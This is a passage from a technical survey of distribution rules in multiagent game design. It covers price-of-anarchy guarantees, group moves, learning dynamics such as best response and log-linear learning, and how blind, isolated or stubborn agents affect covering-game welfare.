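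Li and Marden instead use a state to let agents with little information pursue a shared objective. Each agent controls a number, and the system's cost depends on all the numbers. The state holds every agent's estimates of everyone's numbers. Suppose three agents are in a line, each talks only to its neighbours, and agent 1 raises its number by 2. Agent 1 first raises its own estimate of that number by 6, then passes 4 of this to agent 2, which passes 2 on to agent 3, so all three agents' estimates of the number end up 2 higher. Each agent's payoff falls with the cost its neighbours estimate and with any disagreement between their estimates and its own.

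Li and Marden prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the optimal solutions, under mild conditions on the network, such as having an odd number of agents. But every agent has to store an estimate for every other agent, and the proof assumes a convex cost and continuous variables, so it does not cover a choice between whole sites.

### Knowing which sites are uncovered

In covering problems, one extra number per agent is enough to get past the frontier. Ramaswamy and colleagues have each agent compare two values:

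- V is the value of the best site in its own action set that no other agent covers. Its current site counts if it is there alone.
- x is the value of the best uncovered site that it could get covered by starting a chain of moves. It would take another agent's site, that agent would take a third agent's site, and so on. A site it could move to directly also counts.

If V is at least x, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

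In the bad equilibrium of the three-site game, agent 2 is at C, so V = 0. Agent 2 could take B from agent 1, who could then cover A, so x = 1. Agent 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule, under which it gains by joining agent 1 at B. Agent 1 then moves to A. In the two-site game, once the agents are at different sites, both sites are covered, so both agents use marginal contribution and neither leaves.

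This combined rule has a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy as high as Gairing's. In the best arrangement, x cannot exceed V, because carrying out the chain would then add x and lose at most V, which would raise welfare. All agents therefore use marginal contribution there and none gains by moving, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. For the worst equilibrium, Ramaswamy and colleagues build a second game in which every agent uses Gairing's rule. That equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the second game, whose best welfare is at least as high as the original's, so Gairing's guarantee carries over.

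Even if every agent knows the total welfare and maximises it, the price of anarchy is still 1/2, so more information helps only if the rule uses it well. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their extra information as easy to obtain, but x can depend on agents many steps away and can change whenever one of them moves. Their paper leaves open whether less information would be enough.

### Knowing how many agents can share a site

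Gairing's best credits depend on k, the largest number of agents that can choose the same site. If k is known to be 2, the best price of anarchy rises from 0.632 to 0.667. The trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability also changes, so a designer who accepts a price of anarchy of 0.632 can have a price of stability of 0.705.

Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design*, ask what happens if the designer guesses k wrongly. Their designer knows only an upper limit on k, sets the first few credits for a smaller guess, and fills in the rest to limit the damage. With an upper limit of ten agents, the guarantees are:

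| Design | If the guess is right | If more agents can share a site |
|---|---|---|
| Assume at most 2 | 0.667 | 0.590 |
| Assume at most 3 | 0.636 | 0.604 |
| Assume the full 10 | 0.632 | |

Guessing that k is 3 risks 0.028 to gain 0.004, which is rarely worth it. Guessing 2 is closer to an even bet, with 0.035 to gain and 0.043 to lose. A cautious designer will use the rule for the upper limit, because its guarantee is the same whatever k turns out to be.

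Paccagnan and Marden also give an algorithm in which the agents learn k while they adjust their choices. The agents need no information at the start, and the worst-case guarantee is at least as good as if the designer had known k in advance. In individual games, either approach can perform better.

### Letting groups move together

The agents in the three-site game are stuck because one of them has to move first. If they could change their choices together, they would move to the best arrangement. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, study g-strong equilibria, in which no group of up to g agents can raise total welfare by moving together. One always exists, because no group of any size can improve on the best arrangement. When g = 1, these are the ordinary equilibria of agents who maximise total welfare. When g is the number of agents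 in the team, only the best arrangements are g-strong equilibria.

Ferguson and colleagues extend the linear program from the previous section to compute the exact guarantee for any group size. For covering problems with n agents who may choose sets of sites, the solution is

(n − 1) / (2n − 1 − g)

The following game reaches this bound. For every ordered pair of agents there is a site worth 1, which the first agent watches at equilibrium and the second would watch in the best arrangement. Each agent would also gain a new site worth n − g by switching. If h agents switch together, they gain h(n − g) but leave h(n − h) sites unwatched, so no group of up to g agents gains. For 20 agents the guarantees are:

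| Largest group | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.792 | 1.000 |

Pairs barely help, and it takes groups of nine to match what Gairing's credits achieve with agents who move alone.

Groups are much more effective if each agent chooses a single site. Each site that is covered in the best arrangement but not in the equilibrium then starts a chain of agents, in which the first would move to that site and each later agent would move to the site the previous one left. A group can make the first few of these moves. If no group of up to g agents gains by moving, each of the first g sites vacated in a longer chain must be worth at least as much as the uncovered one. The guarantee is therefore g/(g + 1), or two thirds for pairs and three quarters for groups of three.

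The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 25 agents who have ten options each, giving every agent one turn takes 250 evaluations of welfare, while giving every pair a turn takes 30,000 and every group of five about 5.3 billion. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* that the worst-case number of evaluations over all rounds grows only slightly with group size, because each round with larger groups rules out more joint choices. But that number is exponential in the number of agents even when they move alone.

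They also simulated 25 agents and 100 resources, with welfare that rose until five agents shared a resource and then fell. Larger groups reached higher welfare after the same number of moves. For the same number of welfare evaluations, small groups reached modest levels of welfare at least as often as larger groups, but larger groups reached the highest levels much more often.

The designer can also give groups an objective other than total welfare. For agents who move alone, using Gairing's credits amounts to maximising the game's Rosenthal potential. Ferguson and colleagues compute similar objectives for groups, along with upper limits on what any such objective can guarantee. The guarantees of their objectives match these limits for single agents and for the full team, and are often close to them for group sizes in between.

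These results all assume that a group cares about its total credit, not each member's own. If each member must gain, groups can remain in a bad equilibrium. Under the order-of-arrival rule, agent 1 in the three-site game earns 1 at B and would earn 1 at A, so it has no reason to move for agent 2's benefit. Similarly, the worst equilibrium of the ordered budget games can still have only half the best welfare, even when groups of any size may move together.

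## Getting the agents to an equilibrium

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the agents are already at an equilibrium. In a potential game, they can reach one through round-robin best response. The agents take turns, each picking the action that earns it the most credit given what the others are doing, and stop when a whole round passes without a change. Paccagnan and colleagues note that play also reaches an equilibrium, with probability 1, if the next agent to move is chosen at random.

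### Best response in the two-site game

Suppose both agents start at site B, worth 0.4, while site A, worth 1, is empty. Under equal share, play goes as follows.

| Where the agents are | Potential | Total welfare | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at B | 0.6 | 0.4 | Agent 1 moves to A, and its credit rises from 0.2 to 1 |
| Agent 1 at A, agent 2 at B | 1.4 | 1.4 | Agent 2 moves to A, and its credit rises from 0.4 to 0.5 |
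| Both at A | 1.5 | 1 | Nobody gains by moving |

Under equal share, each move raises the potential by exactly what the mover gains, first 0.8 and then 0.1. The second move lowers welfare because the potential is not the total welfare. Under marginal contribution, the potential equals the total welfare. Agent 1's move raises it from 0.4 to 1.4, and agent 2 then stays at B.

Agents that move at the same time instead of taking turns may never reach an equilibrium. If both agents start at A under marginal contribution and move together, each goes to B expecting to have it alone. Both then return to A for the same reason, and the cycle repeats forever. If each agent randomly skipped some of its turns, eventually only one would move and the cycle would end.

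### Why an equilibrium can be hard to find

The potential rises with every profitable move, but the rises can be tiny and the number of joint choices is enormous. Gairing proved that in covering problems with arbitrary site values, computing an equilibrium is PLS-complete for every list of credits that depends on the number of users. (If the credits don't depend on it, each agent simply picks its best action once.)

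PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where a computer can quickly check any solution and find an improving change if there is one. Here a solution is a joint choice, and a small change is a move by one agent. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for solving one. The result applies to a central computer as well as to agents taking turns.

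Finding an equilibrium is the hard part, but good welfare doesn't always require one. Fast central algorithms for covering problems do without one, and agents can avoid the difficulty by using no-regret learning, which leads to coarse correlated equilibria. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that these are quick to compute, but leave open whether the guarantees of their optimised rules extend to them. They do, because the conditions of the linear program hold for every pair of joint choices, and so also on average over the rounds of play, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium no agent gains on average by switching to its action in the best arrangement. However, the agents may never settle, which is a nuisance if moving a sensor uses fuel.

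### Action sets that make it fast

Agents who each choose one resource reach an equilibrium quickly, even if they have access to different resources. With n agents and m resources, at most nm different credits can occur. Replacing each credit with its rank, from lowest to highest, leaves the same moves profitable, because an agent choosing a single resource cares only about the order of the credits. The potential is then a sum of n ranks, each at most nm, so it cannot exceed n²m. Every profitable move raises it by at least 1, so the agents make at most n²m profitable moves, whatever the resources are worth.

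The argument fails when agents choose bundles of sites. An agent may give up one site for two others that each give it less welfare but together give it more, and the sum of the ranks can then fall.

Agents that choose bundles of resources can still settle quickly in some cases. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a theorem for action sets that form the bases of a matroid. This means that all of an agent's actions contain the same number of resources, s, and that the agent can replace any resource in one action with some resource from any other action and still have an allowed action. An agent that chooses any five files from a list meets this condition, but one that chooses either site 1 or the pair of sites 2 and 3 does not, because its actions differ in size. Under the matroid condition, round-robin best response settles within n²ms rounds.

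The bound is very loose. For the file-storage simulation described earlier, it allows 50 million rounds, but the stations needed at most 11.

### Paying nothing at crowded sites

Under Gairing's optimal rule, an agent's gain from a move can be arbitrarily small because the credits involve the number e. If site A is worth 1,000 and site B 418, an agent alone at B gains only 0.023 by joining another agent at A. The amount each move raises the potential therefore gives no useful limit on the number of moves.

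Gairing's remedy is to give no credit at any site with more than a fixed number of users. For example, the compromise rule from the previous section gives credit of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and then nothing. If all site values are whole numbers, every credit is a multiple of 0.2, so every profitable move raises the potential by at least 0.2. The potential cannot exceed 1.6V, where V is the total value of all the sites. The agents therefore make at most 8V profitable moves before they reach an equilibrium, which has at least 0.625 of the best welfare.

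More generally, for any ε above 0, Gairing shows that such a rule guarantees 1 − 1/e − ε within a number of moves of order

(1/ε) × log log(1/ε) × V

This is useful only when V is small. For 50 sites worth between 1 and 10, the compromise rule needs at most 4,000 moves. If the designer records the same values to the nearest millionth, V is a million times larger and so is the limit. Rounding the values more coarsely lowers the limit but loses some welfare. The result is consistent with PLS-completeness, because a site value with only 30 digits can make V extremely large.

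### Log-linear learning

Best response stops at the first equilibrium it meets, which may be a bad one. In log-linear learning, agents sometimes choose a worse action, so they can leave. At each turn, chance picks one agent, which chooses action x with probability

exp(β × U(x)) / Σ exp(β × U(y)), summed over all its actions y

Here U(x) is the credit the agent would earn from x if the others kept their current actions. The number β sets how strongly the agent favors actions that earn more credit. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at very large β it almost always picks its best action.

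Over a long run, the share of time the agents spend at a joint choice is proportional to exp(β × potential). When two joint choices differ only in one agent's action, that agent is exp(β × gain) times as likely to move to the better one as to move back, and its gain equals the difference in potential. With these shares, the agents therefore move between the two choices equally often in both directions, so the shares stay constant.

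As β grows, play therefore concentrates on the joint choice with the highest potential. This choice has the greatest welfare under marginal contribution, but it can be a poor one under equal share. For example, in the two-site game with equal share, log-linear learning with a large β would keep both agents at A most of the time.

The weakness is speed. Suppose that in the three-site game under marginal contribution, A is worth 1, B 1.5 and C 0.9. The best arrangement, with agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B, has a welfare of 2.5. With agent 1 at B and agent 2 at C, welfare is 2.4, and agent 1 would have to give up 0.5 by moving to A to make room for agent 2 at B.

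| β | Share of time at the best arrangement | Average number of turns to get there from the other equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | About 600 |
| 20 | 88% | About 88,000 |
| 50 | 99% | About 290 billion |

A β large enough to tell 2.5 from 2.4 also makes the agents very reluctant to accept a loss of 0.5.

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes in general potential games. They scale the potential to lie between 0 and 1 and bound the time until its expected value is within ε of the maximum. The bound is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of agents. They consider the exponential dependence unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly optimal joint choice is NP-complete.

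The bound is useless for predicting the number of turns, even in small systems. For ten agents with five options each, ε = 0.1 and a second-best arrangement 0.05 below the best, it allows more than 10⁶⁰⁰ turns, whereas an exhaustive search would check fewer than ten million joint choices.

Games with interchangeable agents are easier, and for them the bound of Maddux and colleagues is polynomial in the number of agents. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies log-linear learning for games in which utilities depend only on the aggregate behaviour of a few populations. This makes the worst-case convergence time roughly linear in the number of agents, even if agents join and leave.

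Log-linear learning also requires an agent to know the utility each of its actions would give. In a variant called binary log-linear learning, the agent compares its current action with a single alternative. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar time bound for this variant and show that their results still hold when the measured utilities have small errors.

Pradelski and Young, in *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, go further by letting each agent learn without depending directly on the others' actions or payoffs. Their method selects a welfare-maximising equilibrium in generic games that have one. However, welfare here means the sum of the agents' payoffs, which matches the designer's total welfare only if the sharing rule is budget balanced. Equal share is budget balanced, so under it the method would find the best equilibrium, but the best arrangement may not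 be an equilibrium.

### Limiting how bad a mistake can be

Log-linear learning keeps revisiting every joint choice, including terrible ones. In *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, Singh and Brown (2026) limit these mistakes by having each agent choose at random only among actions whose credit is within a tolerance τ of the best credit it could get. They study two agents, each credited with its marginal contribution, with diminishing returns and welfare scaled so that the best arrangement scores 1.

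If play stops at some joint choice, the welfare there is above 1/2 + τ. Because returns diminish, at least one of the two agents can guarantee a welfare of at least 1/2 by playing its part in the best arrangement, whatever the other agent does. Since play has stopped, switching to that part must lower the agent's payoff by more than τ. Under marginal contribution, welfare would fall by the same amount, so the current welfare must be more than τ above 1/2.

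Play may also keep moving within a set of joint choices forever. If the set doesn't include the best joint choice, at least one choice in it has welfare above 1/2 + τ, and all have welfare above 1/2 − τ/2. If the set does include the best joint choice, welfare can fall lower, but never below 1/2 − 3τ/2. With τ = 0.1, these bounds are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35.

In one example, each agent has three actions and the two equilibria have welfare 1 and 0.51. With the noise level τ set to 0.1, the agents always end at the better one. With too little noise they can get stuck at 0.51, and with too much they keep moving among all the joint choices.

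Singh and Brown also tried two randomly generated covering games with nine sites and 50 actions per agent, running each setting from 5,000 random starts for 20,000 turns. The worst equilibria in the two games had similar welfare, 0.765 and 0.783, but agents would lose far more by leaving the one in the first game. In that game, average welfare began to fall as soon as the noise was strong enough for play to move between equilibria. In the second game, the noise left only the best arrangement until τ passed about 0.1. Two games are too few to show how often noise helps, and they found no way to extend the proofs beyond two agents.

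### Stopping after one round

The game can change before the agents reach an equilibrium, for example because targets move or sensors drift. *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies what can be guaranteed in covering problems if the agents start with no resources and take a fixed number of rounds of best response.

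Marginal contribution guarantees half the best welfare after one round. Later moves never lower welfare under this rule, so the guarantee holds after any number of rounds, but it doesn't improve. No other list of credits guarantees more than half after any fixed number of rounds, not even Gairing's, which guarantees 0.632 of the best welfare at equilibrium.

The three-site game shows how both statements can be true. Let A and B be worth 1, and let C be worth what the rule gives each of two agents at B. Agent 1 first takes B. Agent 2 gets the same share at C as it would by joining agent 1, so it can stay at C until the last round and then move to B. Play stops with both agents at B and half the best welfare. Under Gairing's rule, agent 1 would move to A if it had one more turn, but the designer cannot know in advance how many rounds it will take to reach that turn. The example relies on ties,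 but allowing only moves that strictly increase an agent's share doesn't raise the limit, according to a later paper by the same team.

For one round, Konda and colleagues give the exact guarantee of any list of credits with f(1) = 1:

1 / (1 + f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n) − the smallest credit)

In the worst game, everyone can reach a site worth 1, and each agent except the last also has a site of its own, worth f(1) for the first agent, f(2) for the second, and so on. Each agent in turn finds the shared site exactly as good as its own, so all of them can end up there. This crowding loses more welfare when late arrivals get large credits, so the formula includes a penalty for them.

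For a given guarantee at equilibrium, the rules with the best one-round guarantee are the same lists that gave the best price of stability. The table also includes equal share, which is not one of these rules.

| Credits for 1, 2, 3, … users | One round, 10 agents | One round, 100 agents | One round, any number | At equilibrium, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, … (marginal contribution) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
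| 1, 0.182, 0, … | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.550 |
| 1, 0.333, 0, … | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, … | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.625 |
| 1, 0.413, 0.238, 0.127, 0, … | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.630 |
| Gairing's rule for any number of agents | 0.298 | 0.209 | 0 | 0.632 |
| Equal share | 0.261 | 0.162 | 0 | 0.500 |

For a covering problem with time for only one round, marginal contribution is the right choice. A designer who expects the agents to settle but isn't sure might prefer the compromise rule in the fourth row. Konda and colleagues stress that Gairing's rule can be arbitrarily bad after one round, but its performance declines very slowly as more agents can reach the same site. With a million such agents, the formula still gives about 0.10.

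The paper also reports simulations of 200 random games with ten agents. Each agent chose between two sites, one from a first group of ten and one from a second group. On average, marginal contribution was ahead after one round and Gairing's rule was slightly ahead after four. The paper equates one round with 30 moves, which doesn't fit ten agents, so it is unclear when the lead changed.

### One round with other welfare functions

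When returns diminish less sharply than in covering problems, marginal contribution is no longer the best rule for one round. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees in terms of the curvature c, which is 1 in a covering problem. The best possible guarantee is 1 − c/2 after one round and 1 − c/e at equilibrium, while marginal contribution guarantees 1/(1 + c) in both cases.

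| Curvature | Best rule for one round | Marginal contribution, one round | Best rule for equilibrium, stopped after one round | Best rule for equilibrium, at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.800 | At most 0.863 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.667 | At most 0.727 | 0.816 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.571 | At most 0.593 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.632 |

*Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) gives a linear program that computes the one-round guarantee of any rule. If the first user of a resource adds 1 and every later user adds 1 − c, the best one-round rule gives each of two users (2 − 2c)/(2 − c). With c = 0.75 that is 0.4, compared with 0.25 under marginal contribution and 0.625 under equal share. The best one-round rule guarantees 1 − c/2 after one round, and the guarantee stays the same if the agents go on to reach an equilibrium.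 As in covering problems, no rule can guarantee more after several rounds than the best rule does after one.

The choice of rule matters less in typical problems than in worst-case problems. Konda and colleagues ran 100 random problems in which 20 agents, each with a success probability of 0.5, defended 30 targets. Each agent chose between two pairs of neighbouring targets, and play lasted five rounds. After one round, the best one-round rule did better in the worst case than marginal contribution or the rule designed for equilibrium. Average welfare was close under all three rules in every round, and welfare hardly changed after the second. The choice of rule therefore matters most to a designer who has only one round and must avoid even a single bad outcome.

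## Designing for missing information and faulty agents

The guarantees so far assume that each agent can count the users of every resource it might choose, and that all of those users are working. If jammed radios or hills hide some users from an agent, it counts too few and may crowd in beside them. If a broken sensor still shows up as a user, the other agents count too many and may leave its site unwatched.

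### Who can see whom

An information network lists, for each agent, the other agents it can observe. An agent applies its usual distribution rule, counting only itself and the users it can see. Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020), in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*, introduced two kinds of compromised agent. A blind agent can't see any other agent, though others can still see it. An isolated agent can't see other agents or be seen by them. Both kinds still choose resources and produce welfare. Singh and Brown call the rest normal agents, who see everyone except the isolated agents.

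In the three-site game without ties, agent 1 chooses between A, worth 1, and B, worth 1.01, while agent 2 chooses between B and C, where C is worth 0.01. The best possible welfare is 2.01.

| Who sees whom | Equilibria under marginal contribution | Equilibria under equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Both see each other | A and B (2.01), B and C (1.02) | A and B (2.01) |
| Agent 2 is blind | A and B (2.01) | A and B (2.01) |
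| Agent 1 is blind | B and C (1.02) | Both at B (1.01) |
| Neither sees the other | Both at B (1.01) | Both at B (1.01) |

The marginal contribution rule does better when agent 2 cannot see agent 1, because agent 2 then goes to B, and agent 1 sees it there and moves to A. Both rules do badly if agent 1 cannot see agent 2. Agent 1 then always chooses B, which is worth slightly more than A. Under equal share, agent 2 still goes to B, but agent 1 no longer leaves in response.

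Other networks can leave a game with no equilibrium. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) gives an example with three agents under marginal contribution. In essence, agent 1 sees only agent 3, agent 2 sees only agent 1, and agent 3 sees only agent 2. All three can choose a site worth 0.9, and each has a less valuable site to fall back on. Each agent wants to be at the 0.9 site exactly when the agent it sees is elsewhere. This cannot hold for all three at once, so at least one always wants to move. Equal share also leaves no equilibrium if every fallback is worth more than 0.45.

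An equilibrium can fail to exist only when there is a loop like this. If the agents can be ordered so that each sees only earlier ones, they can choose in that order and none will want to change its choice. Networks of blind, isolated and normal agents also have an equilibrium. The blind and isolated agents pick their best actions once, and the normal agents then play an ordinary potential game with those actions fixed.

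### What each blind agent costs

Grimsman and colleagues illustrate the loss with five agents who use marginal contribution. Each can watch its own site or a shared site worth 5. The own sites of agents 1 to 5 are worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6. The best arrangement, worth 20, sends agent 1 to the shared site and the others to their own sites.

| Condition of agents 3, 4 and 5 | Agents at the shared site in the worst equilibrium | Total welfare |
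|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 17 |
| Blind | 3 and 4 | 15 |
| Isolated | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 |
| Disabled | 2 | 6 |

When agents 3 and 4 are blind, both choose the shared site over their own, and agents 1 and 2 see them and stay away. When agents 3 and 4 are isolated, agent 2 cannot see that the shared site is taken, so it goes there too. A disabled agent does nothing, but the comparison still includes what it could have produced. Even one disabled agent therefore reduces the guarantee to 0, because that agent may have been the only one able to reach the valuable site.

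For rules that meet Vetta's conditions, k blind or isolated agents reduce the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/(2 + k), or to 1/n if that is larger. Let W be the welfare at equilibrium. A blind or isolated agent takes the action that would be worth most if it were alone, so its action in the best arrangement is worth at most W. Each of these agents adds at most W to the best welfare, and by Vetta's argument the normal agents add at most 2W, so the best welfare is at most (2 + k)W.

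Marginal contribution does better, with a guarantee of 1/(1 + k), if at least one of the k compromised agents is blind and not isolated. The normal agents see what the blind agents cover and add to it, so the blind agents' welfare cannot be lost twice. A game reaches this bound when k compromised agents each choose between a site of their own worth 1 and a shared site worth slightly more, while one normal agent can use only the shared site. All the agents choose the shared site, so welfare is about 1, when the best possible is about k + 1.

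Seaton and Brown call such worst cases fragile. In this game, raising the value of each agent's own site slightly above that of the shared one would lead all k agents to choose separate sites. Noise in the agents' choices also helps. Grimsman and colleagues ran log-linear learning on a similar game with ten agents, nine of them compromised, where the best welfare was 9.55. The equilibrium gave a welfare of 1.05 with blind agents and 1 with isolated ones, and agents choosing at random achieved far higher welfare than in either case.

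### The best rule for a given network

Singh and Brown extend the linear program for full information to any network. They sort agents into classes whose members see the same agents and are visible to the same agents. Each class j can have its own list of credits fⱼ. A resource's label now contains three counts for each class: aⱼ members use it only at equilibrium, bⱼ only in the best arrangement, and xⱼ in both. The guarantee is 1/μ, where μ is the smallest number for which some non-negative weights λⱼ satisfy

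w(O) + Σ λⱼ × [aⱼ·fⱼ(Eⱼ) − bⱼ·fⱼ(Eⱼ + 1)] ≤ μ·w(E)

for every label. The sum runs over the classes. E and O are the total numbers of users at equilibrium and in the best arrangement, and Eⱼ is how many of the equilibrium users class j can see. Welfare depends on the true count, E, while credits depend on what each class sees.

The program grows quickly with the number of classes. For fifteen normal agents it has 452 conditions. It has 5,440 if two of them go blind, and more than a billion if each of the fifteen agents is in its own class.

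The designer can also solve for the best credits, since multiplying a class's credits by λⱼ does not change anyone's choices. Singh and Brown do this only for networks that always have an equilibrium. The program ignores games without one, so on other networks a rule could score well because its worst games have no equilibrium and are left out.

In covering problems, the guarantee is at most 1/2 if there is any gap in what agents see, such as when agent 1 cannot see agent 2. Two conditions are enough to show this.

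- If only agent 1 uses a site, and only in the best arrangement, the condition is 1 ≤ λ₁·f₁(1).
- If both are at a site at equilibrium and only agent 2 belongs there, the condition is 1 + λ₁·f₁(1) ≤ μ.

Together these conditions give μ ≥ 2. With full information, the second condition would contain the credit for two users, which the designer can lower to discourage crowding. But agent 1 believes it is alone, so it gets the full credit under any rule. This is the three-site game with agent 1 blind. One missing link in a team of a thousand therefore lowers the best possible guarantee from 0.632 to 0.5.

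Marginal contribution guarantees at least half the best welfare at any equilibrium when at least one of any two agents sees the other. Singh and Brown prove this with their program, and Vetta's argument also works. Two agents at the same site cannot both think they are alone, so at most one collects the site's value, and total credit never exceeds the welfare. An agent that overlooks others can only overestimate its contribution, so its credit is at least its true contribution. Ten agents need 45 of the 90 possible one-way links to meet the condition. The ring of three agents also meets it, and although its game has no equilibrium, the two bounds on credit still ensure that agents using no-regret learning average at least half the best welfare.

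If a failure splits the team into two groups of any size, each seeing only its own members, marginal contribution still guarantees at least 1/3 of the optimal welfare, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/2.

### Keeping the old rule after a failure

A designer usually cannot predict which links will fail. Singh and Brown therefore tested what happens when agents keep using the rule that is best under full information after some of them go blind. In their tests, j agents at a resource produce welfare j^d, so d = 0 gives a covering problem and d = 1 makes welfare proportional to the number of agents.

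The old rule performed nearly as well as the best rule for the damaged network. With 2 blind agents out of 15, the gap between the two rules shrank as d increased, and with 5 blind agents it was too small to see for any d. Marginal contribution did better than the old rule at d = 0.25 but worse at d = 0.75. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the old rule also stays near the optimum when agents become isolated.

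The gap is largest for covering problems, where the old rule is Gairing's. For a large team, the program's conditions give these guarantees:

| Compromised agents | Marginal contribution, at least one blind | Marginal contribution, all isolated | Gairing's rule, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.152 |

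Singh and Brown prove that once an agent is compromised, no rule can guarantee more than the values in the first column. With one blind agent, keeping Gairing's rule instead of switching lowers the guarantee by 0.113, which is not negligible. But if all the compromised agents are isolated, Gairing's rule has a better guarantee than marginal contribution, because the normal agents cannot see the isolated ones and so play among themselves as before, with a guarantee of 0.632.

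If every agent is blind, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because each agent uses only f(1). The guarantee is then w(n)/n. For 15 agents, that is 0.51 at d = 0.75, 0.13 at d = 0.25 and 0.07 in a covering problem. Blindness does much less harm when a second user adds nearly as much as the first.

In all of Singh and Brown's examples, the best guarantee fell as agents lost the ability to observe one another, and blind agents lowered it less than isolated ones did. They have not proved that these patterns always hold.

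### Increasing returns: ignoring everyone

When each extra agent adds at least as much welfare as the one before, the best guarantee is n/w(n) on every network, the same as with full information. Singh and Brown show that a designer can reach it by ignoring all other agents and crediting each user with the resource's full value v.

The upper limit comes from the game described earlier, in which each agent has a private resource and all share a common one. The first agent to move to the common resource would be alone there, so what it can see makes no difference.

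The rule reaches the limit because it leads each agent to pick the action whose resources have the highest total value. Added up across agents, these totals are therefore at least as large at equilibrium as in the best arrangement.

- Returns increase, so j users of a resource produce at least j × v. The equilibrium's welfare is therefore at least the total worth of its actions.
- Welfare per user is highest when all n agents are present, so j users never produce more than j × v × w(n)/n. The best welfare is therefore at most w(n)/n times the total worth of its actions.

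Dividing one by the other gives n/w(n). Equal share has the same guarantee on any network whenever an equilibrium exists, because an agent that overlooks some users credits itself with too little, and the credits still add up to no more than the welfare. The advantage of ignoring everyone is that an equilibrium always exists and no later failure can disturb it.

### The fewest links that are enough

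Collins and colleagues study covering problems in which each agent chooses one site and its utility is its marginal contribution to welfare. They ask how much the agents must communicate to do as well as they would with full information. They assume that the agents can all be at different sites and that no agent has two options of equal value.

Collins and colleagues start from a strict equilibrium of the full-information game, meaning one in which any agent that moved alone would do worse. They then give agent i a link from agent j only if j is at a site that i could use and that is worth more than i's own. Agent i learns from these links that the sites it would prefer are taken. They prove that the chosen arrangement is then the only equilibrium, so the worst equilibrium is at least as good as the worst strict equilibrium under full information. If any one of the links were removed, the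 arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

In the three-site game, a designer who starts from the good arrangement needs only a link that lets agent 1 see agent 2. With this link alone, agent 2 cannot see agent 1, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Starting from the bad equilibrium gives the opposite link and makes the bad equilibrium the only one. The designer should therefore start from the best arrangement, which then becomes the only equilibrium. A central computer can find this arrangement efficiently when each agent chooses one site.

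An agent never needs more links than it has alternative sites. The paper's timing test used up to 1,000 agents with 11 options each, so each agent needed at most 10 links out of as many as 999 possible. The whole calculation took milliseconds.

Extra links can do damage. In one example, four sites are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four agents can use all of them, except that agent 4 cannot use the 0.8 site. Agents 1 to 4 should take the sites in that order, for a welfare of 3. Five of the twelve possible links are enough:

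- Agent 2 sees agent 1.
- Agent 3 sees agents 1 and 2.
- Agent 4 sees agents 1 and 3.

If agent 2 also sees agent 3, the two agents can settle in each other's places. Agent 4 cannot see agent 2, so it believes the 0.7 site is free and joins agent 2 there. The 0.6 site goes unwatched, and welfare falls to 2.4.

The method requires the designer to know every site's value and every agent's options, but a distribution rule is supposed to work without that information. A designer who had it could simply assign the agents to sites. The method is more useful for deciding which links to protect or repair.

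Telling agents the true values of sites can also do harm. Ferguson (2024), in *On the Role of Information in the Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, proves that it can halve the expected welfare of the worst equilibrium under marginal contribution. The proof uses a version of the three-site game in which B's value is random. Suppose B is worth 1.01 nine times out of ten and 0.9 otherwise, and C is worth nothing. Agents who know only the average, 0.999, always reach the good arrangement, because agent 1 prefers A. Agents who know the actual value can get stuck in a bad equilibrium whenever it is 1.01, and expected welfare in the worst case falls from 1.999 to about 1.1. Under Gairing's rule the loss is never more than 37%, but the best equilibrium can also get worse, which cannot happen under marginal contribution.

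### Agents that take up space

*Robust Utility Design in Distributed Resource Allocation Problems with Defective Agents* (Ferguson and Marden, 2023) considers stubborn agents, which stay at one resource and produce nothing, though other agents still count them as users. A broken camera that keeps reporting its position is one example. The best arrangement is the one in which the working agents produce the most welfare.

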